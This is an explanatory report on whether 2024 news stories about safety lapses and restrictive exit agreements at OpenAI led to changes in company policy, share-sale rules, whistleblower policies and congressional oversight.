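# Effects of reporting on AI lab safety lapses on company conduct and legislation

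## What was reported about AI labs, and how can a story's effect be shown?

Between May and July 2024, four American news organisations published seven stories about safety and secrecy at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Insiders told reporters that OpenAI had silenced departing staff, rushed its safety tests and kept quiet about a break-in. Similar stories about OpenAI and its rivals followed over the next two years. In the same period, OpenAI changed the contracts it offers departing employees, senators wrote to its chief executive asking for explanations, and California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report dangers. The stories may have caused these changes, but employees, lawyers and politicians were also pressing the companies, and some of them had started well before the stories appeared.

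### The stories of 2024

- 17 May: Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it, on pain of losing equity they had already earned. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted the key passage the same day.
- 21 May: Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the company had never given its long-term safety team the computing power it had publicly pledged.
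- 22 May: Vox followed up with leaked documents. They suggested, as Gizmodo summarised them, that senior executives had signed off on the exit terms.
- 4 June: The New York Times reported that a group including nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. The NZ Herald carried the same text.
- 4 July: The New York Times revealed that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The story also ran as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).
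- 12 July: The Washington Post reported, in a story that the Sun Journal also ran, that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date.
- 13 July: The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's secrecy agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that polices American securities markets. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) followed a day later.

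Half a dozen people spoke to Fortune, three to the Post about the tests, and two to the Times about the hack, all anonymously.

### Why the public depended on insiders

In 2024, few laws required AI companies to disclose how they tested their models or what had gone wrong. The American government relied largely on voluntary commitments to safety testing and openness, which more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, had made to the White House in 2023. The commitments were to stand until similar regulation came into force. Outsiders had no good way to check whether companies kept them. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that nobody had meaningful assurance that companies were following their own internal policies.

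OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later alluded to the breach on a podcast, but the details came out only about fifteen months after the meeting, when two people talked to the Times.

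People in that position had strong reasons to keep quiet. Many had signed, or would have to sign, a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise a company, sometimes for life. This is broader than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, because a former employee can break it just by saying in public that the managers are careless, without revealing any secret.

OpenAI tied the promise to vested equity, the share in the company that an employee has already earned. Business Insider explained that equity often makes up most of a person's pay at technology companies. A California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted thought it highly unusual for an employer to threaten to take back vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign, put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Staff of a private company cannot sell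 their equity on a stock exchange, so they depend on tender offers, which are organised sales of staff equity. A company that shuts someone out of these sales can leave that person with wealth only on paper. Kahn's sources told him that they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

The law gave these employees little protection. Whistleblower laws ban punishing people who report specified wrongdoing or danger through specified channels, and the specified wrongdoing is usually a crime or a breach of regulations. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the June group without charge, told the Times that traditional protections typically apply to reports of illegal activity, while AI employees want to warn about risks. A company that rushed a voluntary safety test probably broke no law, so an employee who reported the rush was probably not protected. This may explain why OpenAI's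 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They had hardly any AI law to invoke, but the commission has rules against non-disclosure agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

Members of Congress could also ask companies for information. The easiest way is to send an oversight letter, which a company need not answer without a subpoena. On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators sent one to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with twelve numbered questions and a deadline of 13 August.

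### What research says about exposure and reform

Journalists tend to give a simple account of their influence, in which a story angers readers and officials give in to the anger. David Protess and six co-authors call this the mobilisation model, and they tested it on six American investigations in *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991). Reporters told the researchers about forthcoming stories in advance, so the team could survey public opinion before and after publication. The team also followed each investigation from the first idea to any action officials took.

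The model did badly. Kramer's review of the book, *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, notes that officials sometimes changed policy without regard to public opinion, and that public outcry sometimes led to nothing. Contact between reporters and officials during the investigation mattered more. In most of the cases, officials announced their reforms before the full story had run and treated the exposé as a chance to look like leaders. Protess and colleagues called this arrangement "coalition journalism". The researchers still judged that the stories sped up reform in all six cases and made the problem a priority for officials in five. These effects depended on officials accepting that the problem was real, an available remedy, and a favourable political climate.

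The OpenAI stories include something very like coalition journalism. Whistleblowers gave the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, a copy of their letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Grassley's office passed it to the Associated Press, with a statement from the senator that OpenAI's agreements had to change. On 1 August Grassley wrote to Altman and cited the Post's articles on the tests and the complaint. Because his office had also been supplying the press, that letter read alone could wrongly suggest that a newspaper had alerted him.

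Six cases, even if closely watched, cannot show how much of the reform would have happened anyway. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) studied a larger set of cases, corporate governance violations in Russia between 1999 and 2002. In these violations, roughly speaking, the people in control of a company cheat its other shareholders. Coverage in the British and American press raised the probability that a company would reverse a violation.

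That result could be misleading, because newspapers may pick the crudest abuses, and companies may be most likely to back down over those whether or not anyone writes about them. To address this, the economists used the holdings of an investment fund that lobbied journalists to cover such violations. The fund had most reason to lobby about companies whose shares it owned, and it had chosen those shares at the start of the period, before the later scandals. Its early holdings could therefore help predict press coverage without depending on how bad each violation was. The effect remained when the economists used only the part of coverage that the holdings predicted, a method known as instrumental variables. The method is sound only if the holdings influenced the outcome only through the press. A shareholder can also sue or complain to a ministry, so some doubt remains. The same doubt applies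 to the AI stories, because a source who talks to a reporter may also be talking to a lawyer and a senator.

Newer research examines how companies behave after losing local press coverage. Jonas Heese and colleagues (2022) studied American companies' facilities after a local newspaper closed. Within three years, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, according to the Rotterdam School of Management. Press Gazette reported that the effect was concentrated in counties that had only one local newspaper, and that misconduct increased more at more visible firms. Heese, who was initially sceptical, told Nieman Reports that violations should not have risen if another watchdog had stepped in. But a failing local economy might both close a newspaper and lead plant managers to cut corners, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how well the comparison accounts for local economic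 conditions.

Wide readership alone does not guarantee that a story has an effect. One recent study, summarised by the Journal of Management Studies, found that the extra restraint one would expect from a newspaper's broader reach can disappear where the culture puts heavy pressure on people to succeed and economic forces have a strong hold over the media. The OpenAI stories had large headlines, but this finding is a reason not to infer an effect from headline size.

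Stanford economist James Hamilton has tried to put a dollar value on such effects. For *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), he drew on stories that reporters had entered for their professional association's prizes between 1979 and 2010. He told the American Press Institute that a dollar spent on an investigation can bring society more than $100 in benefits. His best-known example is the Washington Post's "Deadly Force" series. According to FuJo's *Investigative Journalists As Democracy's Detectives*, the Post found that police in Washington, D.C., shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities, and major changes in the department followed. Hamilton counts eight lives saved and values each at $9 million, the government's figure, for a total of $72 million. ProMarket reports his estimate that the series cost about $400,000. On those two numbers alone, the return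 is $180 for every dollar spent.

Hamilton's estimate depends on the assumption that the eight people would have died without the series. This kind of claim, about what would have happened without the reporting, is what is in dispute for AI companies. Prize entries also make investigations look more effective than they are, because reporters seldom submit ones that changed nothing.

### Four tests for a single change

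Researchers can't repeat the Russian or the newspaper-closure study on AI companies, because there are only a few such companies and no county without press coverage of OpenAI to use as a comparison. They can instead take each change separately and ask four questions about it.

Dates can help show whether a story prompted a change or the change was already under way. OpenAI said in the last week of May 2024 that it was forming a new Safety and Security Committee, so publication of the Times story on 4 June cannot have been the cause. The Vox and Fortune stories had already appeared and might have been. But a story can also have an effect before it is published. The officials in Protess's cases acted on what reporters had told them in advance, and a company gets the same warning when a reporter asks for comment. In the Post's story about the rushed GPT-4o tests, an OpenAI representative was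 already saying that the team was rethinking its whole way of working. The team may have been responding to a miserable week or to the Post's questions, and the dates don't show which.

Another sign that a story had an effect is a citation in the company's memo, the senators' letter or the papers that accompany a bill. The letter of 22 July is a very clear example. The senators opened by saying that they were writing about recent reports, and their footnotes list six of the seven stories above, all but Vox's first report on the exit agreements. They did cite Vox's follow-up with the leaked documents, and a separate Vox article of 17 May about resignations among OpenAI's safety staff. They cited Fortune when they asked whether OpenAI would honour its computing pledge, Vox's leaked documents when they asked about non-disparagement agreements, and the Times when they asked how the company would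 protect its models from theft. Not all their questions were based on news stories, and for one about the White House commitments they cited the White House. Even a full set of footnotes shows only that the senators used the stories, since they might have written anyway and cited other sources. A missing citation is even weaker evidence that a story had no effect on a company, because few executives would want to record that press coverage had forced them to act.

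Rival explanations include pressure from staff, lawsuits, lobbying and accidents. Grassley's letter passes the citation test, yet it had at least three other causes. He had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, and his footnotes go back to 2014. The whistleblowers had reached his office directly. He also cited the open letter in which the June group asked AI companies to let employees speak. That letter came out on the same day as the Times story about it, so their effects can't be separated. For some stories, it hardly makes sense to ask whether the press or insiders caused a change, because the press was reporting what insiders had done. If the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened an investigation in August 2024, the complaint would have been the direct cause, and the Post's story would at most have encouraged it.

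The last question is whether the change is binding and has lasted. Protess and colleagues sort the results of an investigation into deliberative ones, such as hearings; individualistic ones, such as a dismissal or a prosecution; and substantive ones, such as new laws, regulations or administrative rules. An oversight letter belongs with the hearings. Neither the letter nor a chief executive's social media post binds anyone, but a former employee can rely on a signed release from a contract in court. Internal bodies fall somewhere in between, and they can be short-lived. OpenAI announced its long-term safety team in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024. A change counts as lasting if it was still in force in contracts, practice or law in late 2026. A company absorbed a story if it responded only with statements, or not at all, and no rule or practice is known to have changed afterwards.

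If a change passes all four tests, the reporting probably contributed to it. But the seven stories came out within nine weeks, nearly all of them were about one company, and each new one reminded readers of the last, so there is no sensible way to tell how much each contributed. A few cases also can't show how likely a future story is to bring change. If three stories out of ten led to a binding change, it would not follow that the next has a 30% chance, because the ten differed in their evidence, their sources, and who held power when they appeared.

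Some effects of reporting will not be visible to outsiders. Heese and colleagues could count only detected violations, and they relied on public penalty records, which barely existed for AI safety in 2024. After reading the Post's article about a rushed launch, a manager might give testers three weeks instead of one, or might let fewer colleagues see the schedule. Outsiders would find no evidence of either change.

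## Did OpenAI free its former staff from their exit agreements?

OpenAI mostly freed its former staff from their exit agreements. Within a week of the first Vox story in May 2024, it told most of its former employees that it would not take away their equity or hold them to their promise never to criticise the company. It kept its confidentiality agreements, and it took another month to loosen its control over who could sell shares. Former staff leaked the contracts and later compared the release emails they received, so outsiders can follow the change almost day by day.

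### How the agreements worked

OpenAI's exit papers included a general release, in which departing employees gave up legal claims against the company. The release also contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. Under another clause, according to the passage of the Vox story that Willison posted, a former employee could break the agreement just by acknowledging that it existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from around the end of May 2024, reprints parts of the contract, including a clause that made signatories liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of the agreement or because they had no complaints.

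OpenAI offered staff nothing new in return for signing. A contract normally needs consideration, something of value that each side gives the other, and Vox found that OpenAI's contribution was to let people keep their vested equity. A letter gave them 60 days to sign "in order to retain such Units", the form that equity takes at OpenAI. In two cases that Vox reviewed, however, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

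OpenAI's control over tender offers also gave it leverage over former staff. The founding documents of the holding company that manages its equity gave OpenAI absolute discretion over which employees could take part in a sale, and let it reduce to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars in shares* (2024) described a further clause that let the company buy out a former employee at any time for "fair market value". Employees had told the tax authorities, each time they received units, that the fair market value was $0, and some asked whether OpenAI could therefore take their shares for nothing. The company answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

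Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose under these terms when he left. He had joined in 2022, and TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, slightly more than his own figure. If he signed, he would keep his units and could hope to sell them at the next tender offer, but he could never criticise OpenAI or explain why he was silent. If he refused, he stood to lose the units, and even if OpenAI let him keep them, it could exclude him from every future sale. He refused. The confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing the company's secrets, but he could say that he had lost trust in its leaders and talk about the contract he had turned down.

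Most departing employees signed, according to Vox. After one declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his equity and sent new papers under which anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

### From the first story to the memo

Kelsey Piper broke the story for Vox on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Sam Altman replied on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that the company was already changing its exit papers and offered to help former employees who contacted him about old agreements. He did not announce a general release from the promise not to criticise the company. Jason Kwon, the chief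 strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On Wednesday 22 May Piper published the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the head of human resources, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023. He may not have read every clause, but these documents gave the company power over equity in several separate passages, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how those passages got there without his knowledge. Some former staff never accepted his account. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and that one declared that Altman had lied to employees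 about what he knew.

On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap also took questions from staff about the contracts at the weekly company meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). That evening, Vox added a fuller statement from OpenAI to its story. OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

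OpenAI sent the memo to former staff on Thursday 23 May. CNBC saw a copy, as did Bloomberg (*OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. Based on that statement, Kokotajlo kept his equity. Some copies also included a line for people who had signed: "OpenAI does not intend to enforce the Agreement".

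### What the memo left in place

A former employee could now call OpenAI's managers reckless, but still could not support the charge with unpublished test results. In a January 2026 post about its policy for employees who raise concerns, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. One former employee who had moved to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argued in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries* that confidentiality had always been the tighter restriction, because most informed criticism draws on things people saw at work. If so, the release mattered more to people who wanted to give an opinion than to those who had evidence.

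OpenAI also kept in force the agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Piper believed this exception covered Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who had just resigned, and probably the group that left to found Anthropic, a rival AI company. These few people were among those who had known most about how OpenAI was run.

The emails differed. Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a non-profit and gave no equity, received one that lifted only the bans on criticism and poaching. The secrecy clause remained, so this person could criticize OpenAI but apparently could not reveal the earlier ban on doing so. Human resources gave permission on request. OpenAI also released the METR employee from only particular clauses, and the employee pointed out that the original contract required both sides to sign any change. An emailed statement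 that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" a contract is weaker still, since a company can change its intentions.

### How many people did OpenAI release?

*Non-Disparagement Canaries* counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed exit agreements and only five who had publicly reported their release. It concluded that OpenAI had probably not sent the release emails to everyone. The post raised particular concern about former staff who had gone on to senior jobs at the American and British AI safety institutes or at organisations that test AI models. Someone who advises a government on OpenAI while secretly bound not to criticise it has a serious conflict of interest. The post invited former staff who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so publicly, so that the silence of the rest would be more informative.

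Piper answered in the comments that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the memo told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed earlier did not always get it, but OpenAI released them if they wrote to human resources.

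Her evidence is better than the count of public statements. She found the half dozen before anyone knew whom OpenAI would release, so she did not choose them because they had been released. They were willing to talk to a reporter and so may not have been typical, but a vindictive company would have had the most reason to leave such people out. Former staff also had ordinary reasons to say nothing in public. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had received a release, suggested that most did not want to join a controversy or attack their old employer. Others may have thought, like the employee from 2017, that the secrecy clause still applied. Bloomberg reported on 23 May that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which is consistent with a general release with some exceptions.

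It is less certain whether the releases would hold up in court. Hilton thought some legal ambiguity remained, but that enforcing one of these agreements would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI. The METR employee had received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable anyway. A court might also hold OpenAI to a written promise that people had relied on.

### Who could sell their shares?

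In the May memo, OpenAI promised not to cancel equity, but it did not promise to let its critics sell theirs. Piper had called for that commitment in her second story, and in late May a former employee wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances. He had not received an answer when CNBC published its report on 11 June.

According to internal documents seen by CNBC, in at least two earlier sales a former employee could sell up to $2 million of equity and a current employee up to $10 million. Former staff usually sold months later. Those who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender offer and had to deal separately with OpenAI or with investors it approved. OpenAI said it excluded them because the law required it to share confidential information with every seller, which had included details of unannounced deals with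 Microsoft.

Less than two weeks later, the company gave up most of this. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), OpenAI set the same sales limit for current and former staff, let people who worked for competitors take part, and promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors would buy.

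OpenAI applied the new rules in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares from about 400 current and former employees. Sharon Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that eligible shares were worth $2 billion, so up to $400 million of them might go unsold. Current staff could sell their full $10 million each, so any shortfall would have fallen on former staff, to whom OpenAI guaranteed only $2 million each, the same as the old limit. In August 2025, Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported that former employees were again among the planned sellers in the next large sale.

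Former staff as a group could therefore sell in tender offers, but a prominent critic had less assurance of being allowed to. The exit papers had limited the offers to people in compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", and CNBC did not report that the company had dropped this condition. OpenAI told CNBC in June that it had always offered eligible former employees the same price, whatever they had signed, and that it expected to continue doing so. OpenAI was describing its past practice and what it expected to do, and it still decided who was eligible.

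### The open letter and the policy on raising concerns

Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google, signed the open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Kokotajlo was one of them. The signatories made four demands of all advanced AI companies, the first of which concerned the problem the Vox stories had exposed.

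OpenAI did not adopt the demands. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline". OpenAI had introduced the hotline in April, before the first Vox story, so press coverage did not prompt it.

In October 2024 the company also published its internal rules for raising concerns. The three-page policy banned retaliation against staff who reported problems in good faith and confirmed that they could go to government agencies (OpenAI, 2024). It treated disagreement about a lawful decision differently from misconduct. If a tester thought a launch was hasty, but not illegal or against company rules, the complaint would go to the team responsible for the subject, which might be the team that had chosen the launch date.

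OpenAI (2026) issued a thirteen-page revision on 12 January 2026. It created a separate category for AI safety concerns, which can go to the board's safety committee in some cases. Staff may report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. The revision also refers to SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, so legal obligation probably explains more of it than news stories from 2024 do.

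| Demand of June 2024 | OpenAI's position by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | Dropped from standard exit papers in May 2024, before the letter |
| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns | An anonymous hotline, run by the company's own compliance team |
| A culture that allows criticism to regulators and the public | Reports to public authorities allowed; no general right to speak publicly |
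| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks once other channels have failed | Not adopted; the policy lists media leaks as misconduct |

Only the fourth demand would have protected a current employee who leaked documents to a reporter. According to OpenAI's policy, the law in the European Union may protect such disclosures in limited circumstances.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports employees of AI companies, reviewed both versions of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it judged the new version the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, and found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of the group's thirteen recommendations. OpenAI told the group that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. The group's main reservation was that an internal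 policy does not normally give employees rights they can enforce in court. American technology companies usually reserve the power to dismiss staff at will.

The initiative says the first publication followed the concerns about non-disparagement agreements. That gives only the order of events, and other pressures came in between, including the senators' July questions about the agreements. The stories probably helped, but the evidence that they did is much weaker here than for the May release.

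### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Whistleblowers filed their complaint with the commission in June 2024, after OpenAI had sent the memo. They objected to the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements as well as its exit terms. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the agreements threatened workers with penalties for taking concerns to federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. A whistleblower whose evidence leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money the commission collects.

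Their lawyers argued that the commission should pursue the matter despite OpenAI's changes. In 2015 it had sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a restrictive confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact the employees who had signed it. The lawyers wrote that an investigation of OpenAI would warn the rest of the industry.

Stephen Kohn, one of the lawyers, said in July that the commission had responded. The Washington Post could not establish whether the commission had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). By late 2026 there was no publicly known enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton told clients in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that the commission had meanwhile lost some interest in enforcing its rule against such agreements.

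The commission still enforces the rule, however. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker for separation agreements under which senior staff gave up whistleblower awards, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports. OpenAI's whistleblowers had complained of a very similar waiver, but their complaint has had no publicly visible effect. The commission may have examined OpenAI's agreements and found them different, may still be examining them, or may never have started.

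### Anthropic's own terms

Vox's stories about OpenAI led people to ask what other AI companies made their staff sign. In the summer of 2024 a user of an online forum, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money for a secret promise never to criticise it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly in early July. He acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

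If McCandlish's date is right, Anthropic began reviewing its own contracts ten days after Vox published OpenAI's documents and before the forum accusation. The reporting on OpenAI seems to have prompted that review. McCandlish instead said the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, but Anthropic already had that mission in April, so it doesn't explain why the review began in June. His promise not to enforce old agreements covered only safety concerns, so it was narrower than OpenAI's.

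Other companies were slower to follow OpenAI in publishing a whistleblowing policy. In November 2025, OpenAI had published its full policy and Anthropic had published a summary of its reporting channels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic later released a policy on breaches of its own safety commitments. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing as of January 2026.

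### Did the stories cause the release?

The timing strongly suggests that the reporting prompted the change. The threat to equity had stood for about five years, and OpenAI withdrew it and released former staff within six days of the first report. If the team had noticed the provision a month earlier, as Kwon claimed, OpenAI might have changed future exit papers anyway. But a set of papers dated 29 April still contained the old terms, and there is no sign that OpenAI had planned to contact people who had already left. It extended its offer to all former staff only after Piper had obtained the documents.

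OpenAI also came close to citing the reporting when it promised to release former staff, because it made that promise in an emailed statement to Piper for her second story. A month later, the company likewise changed its rules for selling shares in tender offers soon after CNBC had described them.

Employee anger is the most serious rival explanation, but it was mostly the means by which the reporting worked. Sources told Vox that its first story had caused a "firestorm" inside the company, and executives had to answer to staff for the contracts on the day OpenAI announced the release. OpenAI depended on those employees and on others it hoped to recruit, while Vox's readers had no direct leverage over it. But much of the staff seems to have learned of the terms from the news, because the secrecy clause had hidden them from current employees as well as outsiders. An employee who resigned in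 early June wrote on the company's internal messaging system that they had been "shocked and angered" when the news about the equity provisions broke. Kokotajlo might have told his former colleagues without Vox's help, but he could not easily have shown them hundreds of pages with their executives' signatures.

The former employee who hired a lawyer before the stories appeared got a different threat from OpenAI, while hundreds of people were released without asking after publication. His is a single case, and OpenAI may have treated others more gently, but it suggests that publicity achieved what one person's legal challenge could not. The Securities and Exchange Commission complaint came too late to have caused the May release, although OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated that kind of trouble.

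OpenAI also gave up little by making the concession. Courts might have refused to enforce the promise it dropped, and OpenAI could hardly have enforced it without a scandal. The company kept its control over share sales, which had real financial value, for longer, and it never gave up confidentiality.

The release has probably lasted. There is no public report that OpenAI has restored the old terms or sued a former employee for criticising it, and former staff took part in later share sales. The protection still depends on the company's own emails and policies, because SB 53 does not address taking back equity. It also applies only to people who have left, so it did not help the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026.

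## What did the senators' letters of 2024 obtain?

Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Sam Altman twelve questions on 22 July 2024 and got a written reply on 31 July from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon described what OpenAI already did, repeated some promises, and avoided the question about who could sell shares. Chuck Grassley wrote on 1 August, and Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan on 8 August, but no written reply to either letter is publicly known. By mid-September, the government had an agreement to test OpenAI's new models, and a board committee had the power to delay releases. Both arrangements still existed in late 2026. But OpenAI had set up the committee before any of the letters, and it was probably already negotiating over the tests.

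### Where the questions came from

Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and his co-signers in the U.S. Senate cited seven news stories about OpenAI but attached only four to particular questions. For their question about government testing, they cited a Politico article about Britain's AI Safety Institute. In their question about reporting channels, they noted that OpenAI's code of conduct requires its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. Their question about a threat involving tender offers had no footnote, although Vox and CNBC had reported the threat. The footnotes therefore probably understate what the senators took from the press.

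Grassley (2024) asked only three questions, but they were harder to answer with general statements. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of Securities and Exchange Commission investigations into OpenAI since 2023, and records of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers had alleged that staff needed the company's consent before sharing confidential information with the authorities, and even one request on file would have suggested that employees believed this. Besides the Post's two July stories, he cited a CNN report on the June open letter. His staff first asked OpenAI for records on 19 July, six days after the Post reported the complaint and three days before Schatz wrote.

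Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Trahan, a House member from the same state, relied most heavily on press reports. Their letter cites thirteen news articles, and eight of its forty footnotes cite the Times story of 4 June (Office of Senator Warren, 2024). That story was their source for a 2022 episode in India, where Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then admitted it. Warren and Trahan also took figures on Altman's private investments from a Wall Street Journal investigation. The investments were worth at least $2.8 billion, and some were in companies that did business with OpenAI. They asked how OpenAI protected itself from these conflicts of interest, an issue neither Schatz nor Grassley had raised.

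### OpenAI's reply to Schatz

On staff, outside testing and government access, the senators asked for facts and commitments, and Kwon gave them some of each.

| Question | Kwon's reply | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | No, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other | Promise |
| Will it drop other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not | Not answered |
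| How can staff raise concerns, and does OpenAI ban retaliation? | Through an anonymous "Integrity Line", among other means; the staff handbook bans retaliation | Fact |
| Have employees raised concerns about cybersecurity? | None | Not answered |
| May independent experts test systems before release? | More than 100 outside experts had helped assess the risks of GPT-4o | Fact |
| Will the government get the next major model for testing before release? | OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" on early access | Promise, if the talks succeeded |

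Kwon also said that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, according to NDTV.

OpenAI had already promised in May not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements, with the same exception for mutual ones. But Kwon added that the company had written to staff again in July and updated its documents. Also in July, the Post reported the whistleblowers' complaint, Grassley's staff asked for records, and Schatz's group sent its letter. Any of these could have prompted the July message, which is the change that pressure from Congress most plausibly helped bring about. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have been responding to the Schatz letter when it posted several statements on X that month, including one about revising its employment contracts.

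Kwon could have given a reasonably good answer on tender offers by citing the looser rules from June and promising never to exclude a critic. Instead he repeated that OpenAI would not cancel equity, which is a different threat from excluding someone from a tender offer. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its discretion over who was eligible, or its lawyers may have preferred a sentence they had already approved.

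His factual answers were less informative than they look. The Integrity Line, which Kwon dated to March 2024 and OpenAI had earlier dated to April, was already in place before the senators wrote. A hotline's existence is also weak evidence that staff use it or that managers act on what they hear. The figure of 100 experts came from a Washington Post report, which the Press Herald ran as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). But employees had complained to the Post about haste, and the number of experts doesn't show whether they had enough time.

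Outsiders could check only some of these promises. Former staff compared their release emails, and the government could confirm whether OpenAI had signed an agreement on early access. Nobody outside the company could check how it treated an employee who used the hotline.

### What Grassley, Warren and Trahan received

OpenAI answered Grassley through the press on the day he wrote. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees". She did not mention the exception that Kwon had described to Schatz's group one day earlier. Altman posted a similar assurance on X.

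Grassley's spokesperson told the Post that OpenAI had not yet provided the agreements his staff had asked for in July. Grassley's deadline of 15 August passed with no public sign that OpenAI had provided them. Warren and Trahan's deadline of 22 August also passed with no public sign of a reply. OpenAI may have answered any of the lawmakers privately, but the public never learned how many employees had asked to contact the authorities.

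Warren and Trahan had asked for details that would have helped them judge whether OpenAI's arrangements worked. They wanted to know how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who made one. They asked which document would prevail if the staff handbook allowed something that an employment contract forbade. They requested a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and a flowchart naming the people who could veto a release.

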